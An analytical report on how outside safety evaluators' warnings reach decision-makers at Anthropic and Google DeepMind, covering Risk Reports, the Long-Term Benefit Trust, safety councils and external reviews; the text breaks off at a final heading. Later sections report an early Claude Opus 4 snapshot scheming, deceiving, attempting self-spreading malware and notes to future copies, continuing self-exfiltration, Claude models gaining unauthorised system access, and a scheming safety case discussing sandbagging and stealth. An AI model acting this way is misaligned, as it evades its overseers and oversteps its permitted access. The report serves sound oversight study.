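Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers its models pose, the safeguards against them and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report covers every public model, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those covered in earlier reports. Anthropic's experts write the draft. The company then collects criticism from employees and "usually" from trusted outsiders, and sends it with the draft to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

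These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. They then "promptly" share their decision and the Risk Report with the board and the trust. Under earlier versions of the policy, the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company went ahead with a release, but version 3.4 does not require that order.

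The outsiders' comments may also go no further than the chief executive and the RSO. Both receive internal and external feedback under the policy, but it lists only internal feedback among the things they must pass on to the board and the trust. The omission may be careless drafting, and nothing prevents them from forwarding external feedback too. Still, an outside expert who tells Anthropic that a draft understates a risk cannot assume that any director or trustee will read her comments.

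The RSO has more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. The RSO approves development and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of violations and decides how to interpret the policy's wording. An evaluator who persuades the RSO has persuaded one of the two people who must approve a Risk Report, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

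Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, was its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing at AI companies. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a co-founder. Fortune reported that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). If Kaplan is still the RSO, both people who judge whether a model is safe enough stand to gain a great deal if it succeeds. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

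Many releases also fall between Risk Reports. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. But the rules on informing the board and trust, and on outside review, refer to Risk Reports, not to these analyses. Anthropic may well apply them to both, but it has not committed to doing so.

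### When the board and the trust must agree

The board and the trust have a veto in one situation, which arises from a change Anthropic made in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the company's commitment to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

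Anthropic can now defend a release by arguing that its model adds little to a danger that other companies' models already create. It calls this a marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Anthropic's response to an outside warning can determine who has to approve a release. Suppose outside testers find that a new model could help a small team make a dangerous pathogen, and that a determined user can get past its safeguards. If Anthropic considers the safeguards adequate, the chief executive and the RSO can approve the release themselves. If Anthropic accepts the finding but argues that two competitors already sell equally capable models with weaker protections, it needs the consent of the board and the trust.

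It will sometimes be unclear whether competitors played a major role in a Risk Report's argument, for example when the report relies mainly on safeguards and mentions competitors only in support. The policy makes the RSO responsible for such judgements, so the RSO may in effect decide whether the trust has a veto. The trustees would see the Risk Report and could object, but perhaps only after the release.

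### How the trust chooses directors

The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. In 2023, Anthropic created a special class of shares for the trust, Class T, which carries no right to profits. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors, with the number rising to two and then three as time passed or the company reached certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

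By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four. The trust had filled three of those, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, LessWrong). The other directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

With one seat empty, the trust's three directors could at most tie with the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. If the board had split evenly over an outside warning, he would have decided whether to overturn a decision he had helped to make. This weakness would last only until the seat was filled, which was partly up to the trustees.

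Anthropic described the trust's powers in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October when it applied to sell shares to the public. The trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised board. It has no vote on other shareholder matters. The founders would have most of those votes through a company holding a single share with 50.1 per cent of the voting power. That share also controls the election of the remaining directors, so the trust and the founders together choose the entire board.

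*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Anthropic's filing. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a trust that can stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true, because the trustees' veto over marginal-risk decisions lets them block some releases without managing the company.

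This arrangement helps evaluators because shareholders cannot vote out a director elected by the trust for delaying a profitable model. But the trustees can influence an ordinary launch only by giving advice or replacing directors, and replacing a director would be a drastic and slow response to a single warning.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats, and four were filled in late October 2026. Lichtenberg lists the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and no trustee may have a financial stake in the company.

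Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four built a career in it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Stubbs could probably follow a technical dispute about how a model behaved in tests, and Bernanke has acted on incomplete evidence in a crisis. But if an evaluator and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about whether a model was hiding its abilities, the trustees would need independent technical advice, which is one reason their power to order a review matters.

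The trust's membership has changed quickly. Two founding trustees left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Cuéllar was not on Lichtenberg's list nine months later. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, described the trust as facing increasing pressure from the planned share sale just as Stubbs arrived. New trustees bring expertise, but they must also learn the history of any dispute between the company and an evaluator, possibly from the company itself.

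### Can anyone overrule the trustees?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the trust could elect a majority of Anthropic's board, argued that the company had not shown that the trustees could do anything its stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and Anthropic had not published the details.

Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but notes that a large enough majority of investors can terminate the trust. On LessWrong, loops read the company's charter as it stood before the share sale, found no provision that would let other shareholders override the trustees, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz, who read the later filing, thinks the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees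 join them. Employees would receive their own class of shares, with votes on a few matters.

The trustees would gain influence if the founders left. The founders' special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in their holding company. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for now, and the trust to run it once the share is gone.

Anthropic defends the trust by pointing to the trustees' independence. It explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted to insulate them from any financial interest so that they could balance the public's interests against those of stockholders. Shah credits the trust with appointing directors, including Hastings, who strengthened the company's governance. There is also a case for letting somebody overrule the trustees, because they choose their own successors and nobody else could otherwise correct a serious mistake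 they made.

The critics are right that Anthropic should publish the trust agreement, because nobody outside the company can judge how independent the trustees are without knowing what it would take to remove their powers. The override probably matters less for a single warning than it seems, because assembling a large majority of investors, or the founders and the employees, takes time, and few companies would want to be seen abolishing a safety body to release a model. The more likely danger is that the trustees hold back because they know they can be overruled.

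Money will add to that pressure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that the company is expected to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market while asking investors for patience. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) finds that the filing gives Anthropic "wiggle room" on its promise to put humanity's benefit first. Public shareholders will have too few votes to force a launch. But a delay that lowers the share price will also cost the founders and employees money, and Mowshowitz thinks their votes could defeat the trust.

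### When an outsider must review a Risk Report

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency of Anthropic's Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic addresses this through external review, in which an outside organisation reads a nearly complete Risk Report and publishes a commentary. The company calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

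External review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version is "significantly redacted".

The first condition requires Anthropic to conclude either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The acceleration qualifies only if progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research, and if automated research was plausibly largely responsible. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not qualify, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Its reason was that such a trend might well continue without accelerating.

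A Risk Report meets the second condition if its redactions remove information a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that this has happened. The trust can therefore make this decision without management's agreement, but only the company's conclusion about the model can satisfy the first condition.

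Requiring both makes some sense, because if Anthropic published nearly everything, any expert could criticise the report without a special arrangement. But a heavily redacted report about a model just below the threshold can escape compulsory review, and the public could do little to check whether the model was below it. METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work dealt with a closely related question, so outsiders can examine such questions if the company lets them.

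The trust can fill this gap. Anthropic gave it two further powers in version 3.2 of the policy, on 29 April 2026. The trustees can request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, which the company must then carry out. They must also approve the reviewers, whom Anthropic selects after consulting the board. They can reject an organisation that seems too friendly to the company, but the policy does not let them choose a replacement.

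These powers depend on a voluntary policy that Anthropic changes often. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board could therefore withdraw the trustees' powers over their objections, though this would be awkward because the trust elects most of the directors.

### Who can be a reviewer, and what reviewers can publish

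Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. Anthropic also wants them to have reasons to be candid, so it rules out, for example, a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the individuals who do the work, nor anyone above them in the organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and their superiors also may not have a relative, partner or housemate at the company.

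These rules cover the obvious conflicts of interest but not some subtler ones. Friends and former colleagues can review each other's work, and this would be hard to forbid in a field as small as AI safety. An organisation that takes no money may still hope for future access, and METR admitted to a similar pressure after the Hugging Face inquiry.

Anthropic gives reviewers unusually wide freedom to publish. They must not reveal confidential information, such as a model's size, cost or design, but Anthropic does not otherwise restrict what they publish. They can criticise the Risk Report, dispute its estimate of the risk, and describe how Anthropic treated them during the review. They are also supposed to judge whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any redacted material is relevant to their disagreements with the company.

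This lets reviewers put a kind of pressure on Anthropic that Transluce can't put on OpenAI, because Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, so a reviewer could say publicly that such a model is more dangerous than the company admits, if she could explain why without revealing confidential details.

Anthropic must also show reviewers everything except what it has to withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It cannot withhold material just because it is sensitive. Since July, it has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. Specialists may do better work on the parts they understand, but reviewers may miss connections between sections. For example, one reviewer might read about the filters that block requests for weapons advice, while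 another reads about a model that tampers with software when it detects no monitoring. If that model also maintains the filters, neither reviewer may see how the two problems combine.

### A timetable for a warning

Anthropic shares the Risk Report with reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The table shows how this could work for a hypothetical report published at the same time as a new model is released.

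| Date (2027) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | Coverage date, the last day whose models and practices the Risk Report must include |
| 1 March | The chief executive and the RSO approve the Risk Report. Anthropic publishes it and releases the model |
| 3 March | The board and the trust receive the report and the decision |
| 10 March | The external reviewer receives the report |
| 9 April | The reviewer's comments are due |
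| 1 June to 1 September | The next Risk Report is due |

The reviewer's comments arrive 39 days after the decision. If she finds the safeguards too weak, Anthropic could still strengthen them or withdraw the model, but it could not recall stolen copies or undo any harm from more than five weeks of use. Some of her evidence would also be ten weeks old, because a Risk Report need not cover the 30 days before its publication.

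Anthropic is free to send reviewers an early draft or to wait for their comments before a release. It intends to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the trust consider a Risk Report, and may later require this. That would help the directors and trustees, but the chief executive and the RSO could still decide before the review was complete unless Anthropic also changed the order of approval.

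The trustees have more control over the timing when a release depends on a marginal-risk argument. Such a release needs their approval, so they could order a review and refuse to decide until they had read it. An outside evaluator's opinion could then stop the release through the trust, but only if the trustees wanted to hear it.

### Can an evaluator approach them first?

The trustees can ask for an outside opinion, but neither the Responsible Scaling Policy nor Anthropic's list of channels for outsiders gives reviewers or testers a stated right to contact the RSO, the board or the trust about a dangerous model.

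Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, lists the ways outsiders can report problems. Security researchers can use a disclosure form, people who find ways around the safeguards can report them for payment through a bug bounty programme, and users can email the safety team. Researchers can also raise concerns informally through their contacts at the company. The disclosure form is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers weaknesses in the company's systems, so it would be poorly suited to a warning that a model should not be released. Anthropic does not explain when a report through any of these channels must go to the RSO or beyond.

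Employees have better options than outside evaluators. They can report a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, one of the recipients must be a director. Anthropic must investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board on such reports every quarter. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. The policy does not require it to notify the trust.

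Some outside evaluators may be able to use this channel too. In December 2025, AIWI examined Anthropic's separate policy on reporting breaches and thought it seemed to cover research partners and evaluation organisations, although Anthropic had written it mainly for employees and directors. AIWI was unsure how far the coverage went and planned to ask. Anthropic has since revised that policy, and version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy refers only to "Anthropic staff".

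If evaluators are covered, they can report in writing to the RSO, or to a director when the RSO is the problem. But this route is for reporting that Anthropic has broken its rules, and a model can be dangerous even when Anthropic has followed them. Apollo Research's 2025 advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, for example, was about the model and did not accuse Anthropic of a breach. This distinction has mattered more since version 3.0, because Anthropic now makes fewer firm promises about the safety level its models must reach.

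An evaluator with a judgement of this kind could try to connect it to a commitment Anthropic has made. The company has committed to keeping its practices in line with what its Risk Reports describe, or reporting any noteworthy changes. An evaluator who found that a safeguard no longer worked as described could therefore fairly ask whether Anthropic had kept that commitment. The belief that the company had accepted too much risk would not, on its own, be reportable under the breach policy.

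External reviewers are better placed than testers, because they can publish their concerns, which the trustees can then read. But publication comes at the end of a review. If a reviewer discovers something alarming in the first week, the policy gives her no right to alert the trustees who approved her appointment. They might well listen to her anyway, but Anthropic could guarantee a hearing by letting any reviewer or tester send an urgent warning to the trust, with a copy to the RSO so that the company could respond.

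### METR's reviews and the July incidents

METR reviewed Anthropic's work before the current rules existed. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that the company's models would act against its intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but disputed parts of the reasoning.

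Anthropic's previous policy required a detailed case that any model able to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher would not pursue dangerous goals of its own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached that level, but admitted on its policy updates page that this level of ability was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. METR reviewed this report too, and again accepted the overall conclusion while questioning some of the support for it.

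These reviews show that Anthropic will let an outsider criticise its reasoning in public, and they probably influenced the rules it later wrote. But they are a weak test of the board and the trust, because METR agreed with the company's conclusion both times. The directors and trustees did not have to choose between management and an outsider who thought a model too dangerous.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later announced changes to its security and alignment work and a plan for METR to review the incidents independently.

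The trust's new powers are poorly suited to such an event. The trustees can order reviews of Risk Reports, but the policy does not mention reviews of incidents, and their right to approve reviewers does not clearly extend to an investigator the company hires after an incident. They could wait for the next Risk Report, which should cover the models' behavior and any noteworthy safeguard lapses, and then order a review of that part, but this might take months. They could also ask about the incidents at their regular briefings, which cover model training, capability tests and safeguards, or advise the company to widen METR's inquiry.

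Outsiders may not find out whether the trustees did any of this. The trust can request a private review, and the policy does not require Anthropic to disclose the request or the reviewer's findings. Confidentiality could make it easier for the trustees to ask, because a public request might look like an accusation. But Anthropic could disclose the number of requests each year without naming the models or reviewers.

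Anthropic must also commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it has followed the main procedures in the policy, and these reviews may eventually produce better evidence. AIWI mentions an earlier review involving METR, in which Anthropic shared some information about how people used its channel for reporting breaches. A future reviewer could check when the board and the trust received each Risk Report, whether the company forwarded outsiders' comments, and how it handled any request from the trustees. Because the assessment covers only procedure, the reviewer could confirm that a warning reached the trustees on time but would not judge whether they were right to act on it or to let the release stand.

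## Google DeepMind's safety councils, and who decides at other developers

OpenAI has a committee of directors that can halt a release, and Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its board. Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops the Gemini models, has no public equivalent of either. The bodies known to review its models consist mainly of its own leaders and staff, and in September 2025 the company stopped naming them in its rules on severe risks.

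### Two councils of insiders

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) described both of DeepMind's safety councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The two councils work together to judge research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles.

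Google (2025) said in its answers to an OECD questionnaire that April that the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews early ethics and safety assessments of new abilities, so it can influence a model while engineers are still building it. The council later reviews the model's results in further tests, and its "decisions inform releases".

An outside finding could help a lot at the early stage. If an evaluator showed the council that a model still in training was learning to deceive its users, DeepMind could change the training, which is easier than arguing about the product once it is finished.

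But the leaders of both councils help run the organisation whose work they review, as some members of OpenAI's SSC did until Sam Altman and the employees left the committee.

### From the launch review to Alphabet's board

Neither council appears to make the final decision on a release. According to Google's February *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at DeepMind called Launch Review approves new models. Other forums review the products Google builds with those models.

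Google's description of these forums does not mention the two safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council still existed in December 2025, when *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) described it as monitoring emerging risks and reviewing safety assessments. The council may advise Launch Review, or the two may share members. An evaluator would want to know how they are related, because persuading a council that advises on a release is less useful than persuading the forum that approves it.

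Directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and senior Google managers take part in a separate body, the AGI Futures Council. It makes recommendations to the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its subjects include technical safety, international standards and support for ambitious scientific projects.

This is the clearest known connection between Google's AI safety work and Alphabet's board, and it could help directors understand a warning that reached them. But the council is advisory and focuses on the long term, so it seems poorly suited to a dispute about a model due for release within days. Google also describes no way for outsiders to raise a matter with the council. Alphabet's directors could presumably stop a release, but like the SSC, they would probably depend on management to tell them of the problem.

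### How the councils' names disappeared

DeepMind's rules for severe risks depend on Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one of these levels when it could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, for example by helping a poorly funded group build a biological weapon. DeepMind also sets earlier alert thresholds to detect when a model is approaching a level.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) named three bodies that could approve the company's response once a model crossed an alert threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. DeepMind named them only as examples and did not divide the work among them, but an evaluator at least knew which bodies to ask about.

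Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published seven months later, removed all three names. Version 3.1 (2026), the current text, added a short section on governance in April but did not restore the names.

| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves the response to an alert** | Bodies "such as" the three councils | Not specified | Not specified |
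| **Who must accept the safety argument before release** | The "appropriate corporate governance body" | The "appropriate governance function" | The "appropriate governance function" |
| **Who reviews the framework** | The AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how DeepMind carries it out | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates and the assessment behind them |
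| **How concerns move up inside Google** | Not described | Not described | "Escalation procedures" exist, without details |
| **When outsiders take part** | If DeepMind needs their expertise | Where DeepMind considers it appropriate | Where Google considers it appropriate |

The new governance section is three sentences long. Google says it has allocated responsibility for risks "across all levels of the organization" and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews include escalation procedures. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team welcomed the update overall but found this section thin. It leaves out who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree.

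Google may have had an innocent reason for removing the names. Large companies often reorganise their committees, so a framework that names them soon goes out of date. Google may also have wanted wording that would cover bodies outside DeepMind. The councils may still do the same work as before.

Even so, the change makes Google harder to hold to account. Under version 2.0, a journalist or an evaluator could ask whether the AGI Safety Council had reviewed a response plan. Under version 3.1, Google can satisfy the rule by getting approval from almost any internal body it considers appropriate, so an evaluator whose contact has rejected a warning cannot tell whom to approach next.

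DeepMind also dropped version 2.0's sentence about putting deployment or further development on hold if existing safeguards might be insufficient. The later versions still forbid an external release until the governance function accepts the remaining risk, but they are less explicit about stopping development.

Which body acts as the governance function matters most when a decision is close. When judging a risk of misuse, Google, like Anthropic, may argue that competitors' models already pose much the same danger. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic needs approval from its board and the LTBT, but Google requires no additional approval.

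Version 3.1 of the framework was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026. Google has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, so a new version could name the responsible bodies again.

### A reorganisation in August

Soon afterwards, in August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive after delays to models and several prominent departures, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He no longer held that post when he supported embedded evaluators in September. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, was to become the division's senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026).

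Google also planned to move DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation in early September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that this would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared losing access.

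After the move, the team may find it easier to object, because it no longer answers to the DeepMind executives who want to release the models. But global affairs has its own reasons to play down a bad result, since it has to defend the company to governments and the press. The team might also hear about problems later because it is further from the engineers.

The effect on outside evaluators depends largely on whether their contacts moved. A contact in global affairs might be able to reach senior management easily but be less able to arrange another test of the model. If the team that moved is the one King led, the move may also have affected the Responsibility and Safety Council, which she co-chaired in 2025. Google could reassure evaluators by publishing the council's current membership and its place in the new structure.

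### What happens to outside testers' results

Google lets outsiders test its models before release. For Gemini 3, it gave early access to bodies including UK AISI and obtained assessments from the firms Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. The outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 designed their own methods. Some worked on the testing full-time, and others one or two days a week.

In its OECD answers, Google said that the results of such tests go "periodically to the internal team and governance groups", and that the company uses them to reduce risks and improve its own tests. This commitment is useful because outside findings are supposed to reach people beyond the staff who arranged the testing. But Google did not say which groups receive the results, whether they see full reports or summaries, or who presents them. A periodic report may also come too late to affect a release that is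 days away.

Suppose a testing firm finds that an unreleased Gemini model gives an amateur more help with a nerve agent than Google's own tests had suggested. Under version 3.1, Google's staff would decide whether the model had reached a capability level. If they decided it had, they would develop safeguards, test them and write an argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. The governance function would then accept or reject that argument.

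The firm's finding could affect each of these steps, but the firm is not guaranteed a part in any of them. If staff decide that the firm's testers were unrealistically skilled, they may conclude that the model is below the threshold, and the governance function might never see a safety argument for it. The framework does not give the firm a right to object, though the firm may have negotiated one in its contract.

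Version 3.1 lets Google give a model to a small number of trusted testers without its full assessment of dangerous capabilities, provided that the governance function accepts the risk. This is sensible, because testing is more useful when it happens early. But an outside tester could then be the first person to discover a serious danger, and would most need to know whom to contact at that point.

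Google works more closely with UK AISI than with most testers. The institute has tested DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, and in December 2025 the two announced a memorandum that extends their work to research. Isaac and Larter say the memorandum provides joint publications, shared research, technical discussions, and access to DeepMind's models, data and ideas. The research covers how to monitor a model's chain of thought, and how AI affects people's wellbeing and the economy.

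These arrangements should help the institute understand DeepMind's models, and regular contact with the company's researchers makes it easier to raise a concern informally. The announcement does not give the institute a say over releases or a route to either council, though the memorandum itself or a separate testing agreement might.

Google has also said it aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A warning could then reach people with more power than any council at DeepMind. But Google decides whether the risk meets these conditions, so the commitment is of little use to a tester who thinks Google has misjudged the risk.

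### A review from public documents

Outsiders can sometimes criticise a developer's reasoning without special access. In 2025 DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company.

The argument's first premise is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (the ability to find and use facts about its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, according to DeepMind's tests. If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals.

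Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method in which reviewers search for doubts that could overturn a conclusion, then build opposing arguments from the strongest ones.

The reviewers' most interesting objection concerns stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers cited two accidents in response. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market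 in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases ordinary checks failed to catch one harmful change, so the damage didn't require exceptional stealth.

The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, because Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers used as their financial threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, and that a model trying to do harm would probably leave more suspicious traces in its reasoning or behaviour. But if a single change to an important system can do enough damage, the model may not have to stay hidden for long.

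The reviewers also thought the tests supported a narrower conclusion than DeepMind needed. They considered the results moderate evidence that the model lacked the stealth abilities of top humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it would lack them in real use. They reached the same conclusion about situational awareness. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging.

Other problems came from missing information. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold. It also had not explained how widely it would use the model. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A mistake in one of those systems could do far more damage than a mistake in a research experiment.

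Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it purely as research. If no decision depended on the safety case, their review could expose a weak argument without affecting a model. The review would have come too late to have much effect anyway, because it is dated April 2026 and Google had already released Gemini 3.

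DeepMind cooperated with the review to a limited extent. Mary Phuong, the safety case's lead author, clarified its main claim before the review began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review's main text contains no response to the criticisms and no sign that either safety council considered them. DeepMind may have discussed them privately or used them in later work.

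The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, found the argument clearer than most public justifications for deploying a model, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They also thought closer contact would have saved effort, because they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

DeepMind's governance function should want a review like theirs before it accepts a safety case. Version 3.1 requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical level, but it does not require anyone outside Google to review that case. A council that reads only the company's argument has to find the weaknesses itself, and its members may share the assumptions of the colleagues who wrote the argument.

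### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published safety frameworks, including Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The list predates Google's April 2026 update, so some of these companies may have revised their frameworks too.

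An evaluator who wanted to warn one of these four companies would need to know who decides on a release and whether outsiders can approach that person. The evaluator cannot learn either from the mere fact that a company has a framework. There is also too little evidence on these companies to rank them against Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

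## Outside findings that changed a model or its release

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several outside findings and what they changed afterwards. Company staff handled most of the findings, usually by fixing a particular fault. In one case, however, the evaluator advised Anthropic against any deployment of the model it had tested.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4, saved during training, for signs that it would sabotage its developers. Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. The early version also schemed more proactively than earlier models and sometimes repeated its lies when questioned. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself.

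Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. These attempts would probably have failed in practice, and the snapshot was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models. But it schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Following this fully would have meant keeping the snapshot from Anthropic's own staff as well as its customers.

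Anthropic quoted Apollo's summary in the system card and replied to it there. The company had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed this largely to the snapshot's willingness to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a model is given before a conversation starts. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, and never used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk hard to judge. Even so, it found the increase in deception since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

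Anthropic released a later version on 22 May 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice two days later. The company had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use, based mainly on similar scenarios in its own automated audits.

That may well be right, but at least one related fault remained. When a test led the final model to believe it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, the model would generally continue. Anthropic had trained against this only very late, and relied on its security to prevent a real escape.

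On the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final tests. The criticism is fair, because repeating Apollo's tests would have been the most direct way to find out whether its advice still applied. The contributor liked the system card overall, though, and thought far worse of companies that neither admit such risks nor take reasonable precautions.

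It is hard to tell how much difference the advice made. Anthropic released a different version from the one Apollo had warned about, but it would probably have kept working on an early snapshot anyway, and its own staff had found the same problem. The case would have been more informative if Apollo had tested the final version and repeated its advice, because Anthropic would then have had to choose between following the advice and launching the model.

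### Government testers and ChatGPT agent

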